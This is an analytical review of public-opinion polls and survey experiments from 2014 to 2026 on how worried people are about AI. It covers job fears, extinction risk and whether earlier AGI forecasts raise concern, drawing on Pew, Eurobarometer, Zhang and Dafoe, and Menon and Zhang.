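In spring 2015, interviewers for the Monmouth University Poll telephoned 1,005 American adults and asked how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Sixteen percent were very worried and 28 percent somewhat worried. In CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016), 1,021 American adults answered more playful questions, including where they would hide from an army of robots. Fourteen percent said they would welcome the robots instead.

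| When and where | What the pollsters asked about | Most fearful answers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014, United States | Whether full AI could end the human race, as Hawking had warned | 27% "probably would" |
| March–April 2015, United States | Worry that intelligent machines could threaten the human race's existence | 44% very or somewhat worried |
| February 2016, United States | How people felt about the quest to advance AI | 15% "dangerous" |
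| February 2016, United States | Whether human or artificial intelligence is the greater threat to humanity | 30% artificial |
| Early 2016, Britain | Whether AI threatens humanity's long-term survival | 36% agreed |

Question wording explains the differences between the American figures much better than changes in public opinion, which would require fear to have risen by 17 points in four months and then fallen by at least 14 points within a year. Monmouth's respondents could express mild concern by saying they were "somewhat" worried. CBS's respondents had to choose one description of AI research, so those who thought it both important and dangerous could give only one of those answers, and 53 percent of the sample chose "important". One of CBS's two figures is twice the other, although both come from the same people in the same telephone call.

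Monmouth repeated one older question, about whether AI would do society more harm or more good. When another company asked it in 1987, 39 percent of Americans expected more harm and 20 percent more good. In 2015 the figures were 42 and 11 percent. Pessimism about AI was already common in the 1980s, when hardly anyone was promising general AI. The share expecting more good had fallen by 2015, but two polls 28 years apart can't show whether it fell in the 2010s.

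### European attitudes to robots, 2012 to 2017

The best repeated measure from the decade comes from the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, which asked about robots in March 2012, December 2014 and March 2017. Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, analysed the answers of 80,396 people in 27 countries. Interviewers described a robot as a machine that helps with everyday or dangerous tasks without constant guidance, such as a cleaner or a factory co-worker. They then asked people for their general view of robots and how comfortable they would be with robots in particular jobs. The table gives the averages on scales from 0 to 9, where 9 is most favourable.

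| | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in general | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 |
| A robot assisting you at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| A robot operating on you | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| Robots caring for elderly or infirm people | not asked | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | not asked | 2.71 | 2.87 |

People's general view of robots became less favourable, though it was still positive on average in 2017. To judge the size of the change, Gnambs and Appel divided it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers are spread:

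(5.79 − 6.20) ÷ 1.93 ≈ −0.21

The equivalent figure for robots at work was −0.30. These effects are more substantial than they look, because studies that try to change people's attitudes shift them by only about 0.22 on average, and Gnambs and Appel were observing opinion without trying to influence it.

The poll results fit worry about jobs better than fear of superintelligence. Comfort with robots at work fell by 0.92 points, and about nine tenths of that fall came after December 2014. People became slightly more comfortable with robot surgeons and driverless cars. Comfort with both should have fallen if the warnings from Hawking and Musk had made people afraid of intelligent machines in general. Gnambs and Appel suggest that news stories about robots replacing workers may have made people less comfortable with robots at work, but they could not test this.

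A cleaning robot is also very different from AGI. Someone could be comfortable with cleaning robots but afraid of superintelligence, or the reverse, so the Eurobarometer shows only that Europeans became warier of a related technology while optimism about AI grew.

### What Americans expected in 2018

In June 2018, YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults about both timing and danger for Zhang and Dafoe (2019), *Artificial Intelligence*. Zhang and Dafoe defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. The median respondent gave HLMI a 54 percent chance of existing by 2028, a 70 percent chance by 2038 and an 88 percent chance by 2068.

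The public's timelines were much shorter than the experts'. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers with the method Grace's team had used for AI researchers, the public gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers. The researchers had a stricter definition, but *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of Zhang and Dafoe's report from the Center for the Governance of AI, argues that the difference in definitions cannot explain such a large gap. Toby Walsh's survey found a similar gap. Readers of a news article about AI gave a median date of 2039, 22 years earlier than his experts' date.

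The respondents who expected HLMI so soon did not treat AI as a pressing danger. Zhang and Dafoe asked each of them to rate the impact of five global risks from a list of 15 and the chance of each happening within ten years. On average, respondents gave harmful consequences of AI a 45 percent chance, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest of the 15. AI scored 2.29 out of 4 for impact, higher only than the failure to address climate change, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*. AI ranks last of the 15 risks when likelihood is multiplied by impact.

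Zhang and Dafoe offer two explanations: the average American may not have thought of AI as a serious global risk, or people may have worried about advanced AI but expected the harm to come more than ten years later. The second is possible, since 34 percent thought HLMI would be harmful in the long run, including 12 percent who thought it could be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction. But it requires many people to have expected HLMI within the decade and its dangers only later.

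Another possible explanation is that many respondents had no firm views on dates or probabilities. Added together, their average answers imply that more than eight of the 15 disasters would happen within ten years, each seriously harming at least a tenth of the world's population. Zhang and Dafoe suspect that people tended to choose the middle answer, 40 to 60 percent. The same tendency could explain the 54 percent chance given to HLMI by 2028. The public probably expected HLMI earlier than the experts, but the exact date of 2026 means little.

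The public was also more pessimistic than the researchers. On a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good), the public's average expectation for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was −0.17, compared with 0.08 for the researchers. The difference is small, and the surveys asked the question differently. Grace's team asked for the probability of each outcome, while Zhang and Dafoe's respondents picked one.

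### The jump in 2023

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The wording was slightly different in the first year (Pew Research Center, 2026). The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

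| | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023. Pew's December survey began about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and concern had barely changed from the year before.

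British answers followed the same pattern. The share who put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction was 5 percent in 2016 and 7 percent in February 2022, then reached 17 percent in 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. No other cause rose in that time. The share who wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI had started to rise somewhat earlier, from 27 percent in 2016 to 44 percent in 2022, and reached 64 percent in 2023. The Covid pandemic may have contributed to the increase between 2016 and 2022 by making people keener on contingency plans of every kind.

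Monmouth repeated its 2015 questions in January 2023, with 805 adults. According to Monmouth University Poll (2023), the share who were at least somewhat worried about a threat to humanity's existence had risen from 44 to 55 percent. The polls have margins of error of 3.1 and 5.7 points, so the margin for the difference between them is:

√(3.1² + 5.7²) ≈ 6.5 points

The 11-point rise is therefore probably real, but it could have happened at any time between 2015 and 2023. Other fears hardly changed over that period. The share who thought intelligent machines would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72 to 73 percent, and the share who expected AI to do society more harm than good went from 42 to 41 percent.

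The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is the only one of these series to track both worry and expected dates. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) compare its results from late 2021 and spring 2023, each from a new sample of more than 1,100 American adults. People felt significantly more threatened by AI in 2023 and expected sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences, to arrive sooner. Their median forecast was five years. Sixty-three percent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

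Between surveys, respondents' expected dates moved earlier and worry rose, as one would expect if shorter timelines make people worry. But the dates were for sentient AI, which is different from general intelligence, and one in five respondents in 2023 believed that some AI systems were already sentient. Each survey also used new people, so nobody can tell whether the individuals who came to expect earlier dates were the ones who became more worried.

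### Since 2023

Overall concern in Pew's surveys has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since 2023, but by 2026 it had risen from 42 to 55 percent among adults under 30 and fallen from 59 to 47 percent among those aged 50 to 64. The research organisation Rethink Priorities also found little overall change between 2024 and early 2025 in its repeated survey, Pulse.

Other pollsters have found rising worry. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63 percent of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, seven points more than two years earlier. This is compatible with Pew's results because Pew asks whether people are more concerned or more excited, while Fox asks how worried they are. Someone who was already more concerned than excited and then became very worried would change Fox's figure but not Pew's.

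In 2026 pollsters often asked how people felt about the pace of AI development. In February, 63 percent of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In early May the figure was 71 percent in a YouGov poll (2026). In the newest poll, by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 8 October 2026).

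That poll came out a few weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew public attention to the risk of extinction, yet its headline figure was almost the same as Pew's from February. The comparison is weak, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everyone. Still, these figures do not show a large rise in alarm after the September warnings.

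"Too fast" can also mean either that superintelligence is coming before anyone can control it or that an employer has replaced its telephone staff with a chatbot. In March 2026 a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This comes closer to measuring a change in expected timelines, but it covers AI in general rather than AGI.

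### Jobs, privacy and control

In polls, most Americans say they expect ordinary harms from AI. McClain and Park found that 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 61 to 73 percent, which may help explain why their overall concern has grown so much. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71 percent expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

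In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked people how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage 13 possible problems with AI. Data privacy ranked first, with an average score of 2.62 on a scale from 0 to 3. A critical failure of AI systems ranked last with 2.47, below even biased hiring software, although the description given to respondents mentioned the deaths of 10 percent or more of all humans. The scores are close together, and Zhang and Dafoe think respondents rated the failure lower because it seemed less likely.

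People now express more concern about losing control of AI when asked about it directly. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, which he said people relate to.

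### How much AI matters beside other problems

Polls show people's priorities better when they make people choose between issues than when they ask about one issue at a time, because people can call almost anything important on its own. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to communicate AI risk, notes that the public broadly favours strong regulation of AI but ranks it low beside other issues. Even after concern about AI jumped in 2023, fewer Britons named it as a likely cause of human extinction (17 percent) than nuclear war (55 percent), climate change (38 percent) or pandemics (29 percent). The share who expected human extinction in their lifetime had not risen since the year before. When YouGov asked what first came to mind about AI, 17 percent mentioned an apocalypse and 52 percent mentioned everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society.

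People who follow AI closely tend to overestimate how prominent it is among the public's concerns. When Epoch AI scored forecasts about 2025, it found that the forecasters had made this mistake. AI became more prominent in American politics in 2026, when the data centres that run it were an issue in several major midterm races, but voters can object to a data centre without having any opinion about AGI.

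### Other countries

Concern about AI was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew polled than in the United States, according to Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*. *What does the public think about AI*, the Center for the Governance of AI's review of earlier polls, found that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. These differences make it harder to argue that progress in AI alone frightens people, since news of it reached most of these countries at about the same time.

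International comparisons of how many people think robots and AI require careful management are poor evidence of public alarm. In 2017, 88 percent of people in the European Union agreed that they do, as did 82 percent of Americans in 2018. The figure was 93 percent in Sweden and 91 percent in Denmark, which were among the countries that liked robots most in Gnambs and Appel's analysis, so Swedes evidently did not mean that they were afraid. It is sensible to agree that a powerful technology needs careful management.

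### What the timing can and cannot show

Public worry rose while optimism was growing, but the two did not rise together year by year. Europeans became more wary of robots between 2012 and 2017, mainly about their use at work. The share of Britons who saw AI as a leading extinction risk barely changed between 2016 and early 2022, although AlphaGo, GPT-2 and GPT-3 all made news in those years. The biggest increases in worry came in 2023.

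Several events in 2023 could have worried the public, so the cause cannot be identified from the date alone. Millions of people tried ChatGPT, famous scientists warned of extinction, and AI researchers now expected human-level AI 13 years sooner than in their previous forecast. Fear can also affect expectations, since someone who has just read an alarming article may come to expect powerful AI sooner. The AIMS results would look the same whether expectations raised fear or fear changed expectations.

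Pew's overall measure of public concern stayed level between 2023 and 2026, even though AI improved enormously and the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half. This is evidence against the theory that more impressive AI automatically means more worry. One possible reason concern didn't rise is that the public already expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fairly soon. If the typical American already thought in 2018 that HLMI was about as likely as not within ten years, news of fast progress only confirmed that belief.

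People who have heard more about AI are not reliably more afraid of it. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, 44 percent of those who had heard a lot about recent developments were worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence, compared with 47 percent of those who had heard nothing. But these groups also differed in education, and college graduates were much less worried than people who had not studied beyond high school. To find out how an earlier predicted date for AGI affects people's fears, researchers have to vary only the date they give people.

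## Whether expecting general AI soon makes people worry

Almost no experiments have changed only when people expect general AI to arrive. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closest in 2024, but they asked about worry over jobs, not about people losing control of machines. The other evidence comes from one event that shocked a whole country and from experiments with messages about what AI will do.

### The AlphaGo match

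In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go in Seoul. Few Koreans had expected this result. Hyung Gu Lynn of the University of British Columbia wrote after the second game that top professionals, including Lee, had been confident of an overwhelming human victory. Lee called himself "nearly speechless". The match was a little like an experiment, because it gave a whole country the same surprising evidence of AI progress within a week.

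For *Us vs. Them* (2017), Oh and colleagues interviewed 22 people about how they experienced the AlphaGo match. The interviewees spoke of AlphaGo as an "other", as if it were comparable to a human being, and feared it might come to threaten their existence. Oh and colleagues describe the relationship between people and AI as confrontational.

Interviews like these can uncover fears that a poll with fixed answers would miss, such as the sense of facing a rival. But they don't measure how common those fears were, and people willing to talk at length about AlphaGo had probably thought about it more than most. The study also had no comparison group, since Koreans who hadn't heard about the match would have been hard to find.

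After the match, Google, DeepMind's owner, wrote that it was still "a long way" from a machine that could flexibly do the full range of human intellectual tasks, so the interviewees' dread did not come from a promise that general AI was near. But people may have come to believe it was near on their own. AlphaGo succeeded about a decade earlier than experts had expected, so it was natural to suspect that their other forecasts were too late as well. The interviews don't show whether the match frightened people by making AGI seem closer or simply by showing them a machine defeating a national hero.

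The South Korean government reacted quickly. President Park Geun-hye hastily arranged a meeting with AI experts and announced a science and technology council, which she would chair herself, according to HeraldK's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D*. Its job was to make research spending much more productive. The science ministry published a strategy for building up the AI industry and promised a broader one on AI's effects on society later that year, as described in World Bank's *What is Korea’s Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?*

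Most of this response was an attempt to get more AI, which makes sense if people feared falling behind but is odd if they feared an existential threat. Some people in South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* thought South Korea had already lost its chance to compete in AI. "Worry about AI" can mean either fear, and the two lead to nearly opposite policies.

Some of the reaction may also have been older plans with a new justification. Maeng (2018), in *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, studied how people used the phrase "AlphaGo shock" alongside "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a slogan the World Economic Forum had promoted just before the match. Maeng argues that both phrases were so vague that people could use them to support discussions they were already having.

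News of the match alarmed some people more than others. Chinese newspapers followed it intensely, but were more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as no threat. Koreans have had ten years to get used to Go programs that play better than any person. *When AI Becomes Routine* (2026), a study of Korean Go commentary over that decade, quotes commentators who simply pass on the program's advice ("It says to block on this side now") or remark that a human would struggle to find its move. Their comments show that people can come to treat a superhuman machine as a routine source of information, though commentary on a board game is a poor guide to what the public thinks about AGI.

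### An experiment with three dates

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Depending on the group, the text said this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group read no forecast.

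Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's jobs, and rated how worried they were about job losses. They also gave their views on policies including limits on automation, money for retraining, and a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone). Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in worry between the 2026 and 2060 groups must come from the date or chance.

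Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs than later ones did, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, 2025). Taken together, though, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group. Neither the forecasts nor their dates changed participants' views on policy.

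Press accounts differ on which date caused the most worry. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news article from Menon's university, contradicts itself by reporting both that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious and that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 forecast caused more worry than the 2026 one.

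The abstract is the safest guide, and some arithmetic suggests how the confusion could have arisen. If the four groups were the same size, each had 610 people. The margin of error for a difference in average worry, measured in standard deviations, would then be:

Between any two groups: 1.96 × √(1/610 + 1/610) ≈ 0.11

Between all three forecast groups and the control group: 1.96 × √(1/1,830 + 1/610) ≈ 0.09

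If every forecast raised worry by 0.10 standard deviations, whatever its date, the combined comparison would probably detect the effect. Each forecast tested separately would probably not reach significance, but one of the three could easily do so by chance. So even if the date made no difference, we might see a significant combined result and, among the individual forecasts, a significant result only for 2060.

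The experiment was big enough that Menon and Zhang would very probably have seen it if reading "2026" instead of "2060" had made even a small difference to worry. Researchers conventionally call a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations small, and that is nearly twice the margin of error between two groups.

Zhang, who also ran the 2018 poll with Allan Dafoe, got similar results on policy in the 2010s. One essay in Zhang's doctoral dissertation examined how experts' forecasts about automation affected Americans' beliefs about the future of work and what they wanted the government to do. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) summarises a paper by Zhang that reports three experiments. In these experiments, making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. It also did not reduce their opposition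 to globalisation, as it might have if they had started to blame machines instead of foreign trade for lost jobs.

### Whether people believed the dates

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have seemed more credible than a claim that AI would replace workers within two years. This is plausible, since people could see in March 2024 that their workplaces had changed little. But Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found each forecast, and their explanation has two problems.

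One possibility is that the 2026 date had no effect on some Americans because it told them nothing new. Many already expected general AI very soon. In the 2023 AIMS survey, the median forecast for AGI was only two years away, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024). *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of the same research, gives a median of five years for human-level AI. The two terms mean much the same, so the gap suggests that many respondents were unsure about them. Still, people who give such answers are unlikely to dismiss 2026 as absurd.

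The other problem is that the 2060 forecast, according to ScienceBlog, raised worry about job losses *within the next decade*. Someone who believed that transformative AI would arrive in 2060 should have become calmer about the next ten years. Those who became more worried were probably reacting to the list of threatened professions and taking little notice of the year, or perhaps they imagined a gradual process that would cost many jobs before it ended in 2060.

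Belief that general AI will arrive soon also varies between countries, or at least between surveys. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports the predictions of about a thousand Swedes. Nearly 72 percent thought AI would never do all jobs as well as humans, and 66 percent thought uncontrollable superintelligence would never exist. Older respondents tended to expect superintelligence sooner, and those who rated their knowledge of AI more highly tended to expect it later, though both links were weak. A forecast of 2026 would have met far more disbelief in this group than among the Americans in the 2023 survey.

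A more basic difficulty is that the forecasts only slightly changed readers' own estimates of when automation would come, and Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about it stubborn. For a forecast to raise worry through expectations, it has to change the date people expect, and the new date has to worry them.

Effect on worry = change in expected date × extra worry for each year sooner

Suppose, as an invented example, that expecting general AI a year sooner raises worry by 0.05 standard deviations. If people came to expect it ten years sooner, worry would rise by half a standard deviation, which is a large change in public opinion. But if a short text leads the typical reader to expect it only one year sooner, worry would rise by 0.05, less than half the margin of error for the difference between two of the experiment's groups. The experiment would probably find no effect, even though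 expectations strongly affected worry.

Menon and Zhang's result is therefore good evidence that putting an earlier date in a short text does little to increase worry about jobs, but much weaker evidence about people who actually come to believe that AGI is near.

### Messages about harm

People respond more clearly to messages about what AI will do. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Most people in each country were already pessimistic. In the control group, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene.

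The other respondents each read one of three invented political statements. The optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and combined the other two statements. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and wrote their reasons. The table shows the difference from the control group in percentage points.

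| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

These effects are moderate, and part of them may be repetition, since someone who has just read that AI will destroy jobs is likely to mention jobs when asked for a reason. Each statement also promised its own policies, which Menon and Zhang's forecasts apparently did not, so some readers may have been agreeing with the imaginary politician instead of responding to the prediction.

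Sample size may explain some of the contrast with Menon and Zhang, who found no effect on policy views. With 610 people in each group and a yes-or-no question, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about 5.6 points. They could easily have missed effects as small as those of the optimistic and balanced statements, and even the effect of the pessimistic one would have been close to the margin of error.

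Battiston and colleagues also tested whether people would act. They offered everyone a choice of three real Change.org petitions, one matching each statement. Almost 43 percent said they intended to sign one, but only about 3 percent did. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced people's willingness to sign by about 3 points, and the pessimistic one, despite its effect on opinions, did not lead many more people to sign. The statements had the most effect on people who started with the opposite view, so they brought the two sides slightly closer together. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians, who often look for issues that divide voters, had said so little about AI.

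None of the statements mentioned extinction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) did test messages about catastrophe, in three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried respondents much more throughout. This is evidence against the common complaint, which Bareis and colleagues also make, that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. The evidence is incomplete because the complaint is partly about politicians and research funders, whom the experiments did not study.

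These results fit the 2010s fairly well. Newspapers printed many stories about Hawking's and Musk's warnings, which would have raised readers' concern about extinction, but worries about work and privacy stayed more common.

### Why extinction messages come last

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a test of which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a politician. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, to 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

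In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although according to the paper's abstract it came last in every group. Three messages are also not many to represent a theme, since the low average for mental health was mainly due to one badly received message about an AI therapist.

The method measures which messages people find most compelling, not how much the messages worry them. People had to call one of the four messages the least compelling, so some message had to rank last even if all 18 alarmed them. A message about extinction could raise concern, as in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and still rank below one about children every time, so the two results are compatible. Trippenbach and colleagues also work for organisations that want the public to demand regulation of AI, so they were looking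 for the best campaign message rather than studying what people fear.

Three psychological tendencies, found in research on other subjects, may explain why messages about extinction from AI fail. People defensively avoid or reject reminders of death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself seems unrealistic. They also engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

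Nuclear war is an obvious counterexample, because it also threatens mass death but has produced large protest movements. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, is one of the paper's own examples of a film that mobilised the public. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many viewers remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is a good reply, but it makes the explanation depend almost entirely on the third reason. If people could think about nuclear war, a general refusal to think about death cannot explain why they don't think about dangerous AI.

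### From expectation to worry

The simplest reason expecting general AI soon might worry people is that the risk feels closer. Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which concerns how people's sense of time affects their judgement of risks. The theory suggests that something two years away should feel more real, and so more frightening, than something 36 years away. Their experiment, the most direct test of this idea for AI, gave it little support. They connect this result to a larger body of research in which making a risk feel closer does not reliably increase support for policies against it.

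A predicted date may do little to make something feel close. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which people read either about one identifiable victim or statistics about victims. Those who read about the identifiable victim were slightly more concerned about the risk, and most of the difference seemed to come from how vivid they found the scenario. Whether they felt the risk was controllable made almost no difference. Vividness would also explain why the AlphaGo match made such an impression, since millions of people could watch Lee lose.

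It is harder to assess whether people feel they have a personal stake. In another American experiment, people who read about automation became more anxious about jobs in general but not about their own. They also thought companies were justified in automating, and they did not want more government intervention. Trippenbach and colleagues found something similar in focus groups. Participants cared a lot about jobs but often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. This could explain how a forecast can make people worry more about unemployment without changing their policy views.

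American workers may have begun to take the threat more personally since then. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average worker put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent. That estimate combines a near date, a specific harm and a personal stake, which none of the 2010s forecasts did for most readers.

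Distrust of the people who forecast AGI could either reduce worry or increase it. In the 2023 American survey, only 23 percent trusted AI companies to put safety before profits, and 27 percent trusted an AI's creators to keep control of it. Two years later, Trippenbach and colleagues reported that 42 percent of people across five countries thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent thought they did. Someone who distrusts a company may dismiss its forecast of AGI as advertising. But if they believe the forecast, they have more reason to be afraid, because they think the people building AGI are careless or greedy.

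The same announcement could frighten one person but not another, and averaging their responses would hide the difference. An experiment could test this by attributing the same forecast to a company, a university scientist and a critic of the industry. Menon and Zhang attributed theirs to unnamed experts, and they list forecasters' credibility among the things they did not examine.

### One short text and ten years of coverage

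The experiments measure the effect of reading one message once. During the 2010s, people came across the idea of dangerous AI repeatedly, in newspapers, films, company announcements and conversations with friends. People often trust a friend more than a stranger's text in a survey. Repetition can make an idea familiar enough to believe, but it can also make people bored of it. Researchers cannot tell which effect is larger from an experiment with one text.

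Most of the experiments also measured opinions within minutes, so even a clear result may not reflect lasting worry. In one experiment, though, workers who read about AI and its effects on society changed their attitudes even when the information contradicted their earlier views, and the change was still there days later. The experiment doesn't show whether such a change would last a decade.

By 2024, nearly everyone had heard of ChatGPT, and many had seen scientists on the news warn about extinction. This also limits the experiments, because even a control group that is shown no message has absorbed years of such coverage. An experiment therefore measures only what one more message adds. The first warnings people heard may have had a much bigger effect. Hawking's 2014 warning, for example, may have been the first serious claim about dangerous AI that many people had come across outside science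 fiction.

An experiment in 2014 would still not necessarily have found larger effects. Readers then had no chatbot to make general AI seem plausible, and might have found a date of 2026 just as hard to believe as people did in 2024. The effects measured in the 2020s could therefore be larger or smaller than those in the 2010s would have been.

Researchers had less reason to run such experiments at the time. Zhang's studies of automation were an exception, and they were about the threat to jobs, which was already a political issue after Frey and Osborne's work became famous. The date of AGI mattered mainly to specialists until ChatGPT's release, when company leaders began to talk publicly about human-level AI arriving within a few years. A newspaper reader in 2024 might have seen a forecast like Menon and Zhang's 2026 one, but ten years earlier a forecast of AGI within two years would have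 seemed absurd.

Menon and Zhang recommend surveying the same people several times, but nobody seems to have done this with members of the public during the 2010s. Although researchers can repeat experiments, they can no longer survey the public as it was in 2014.
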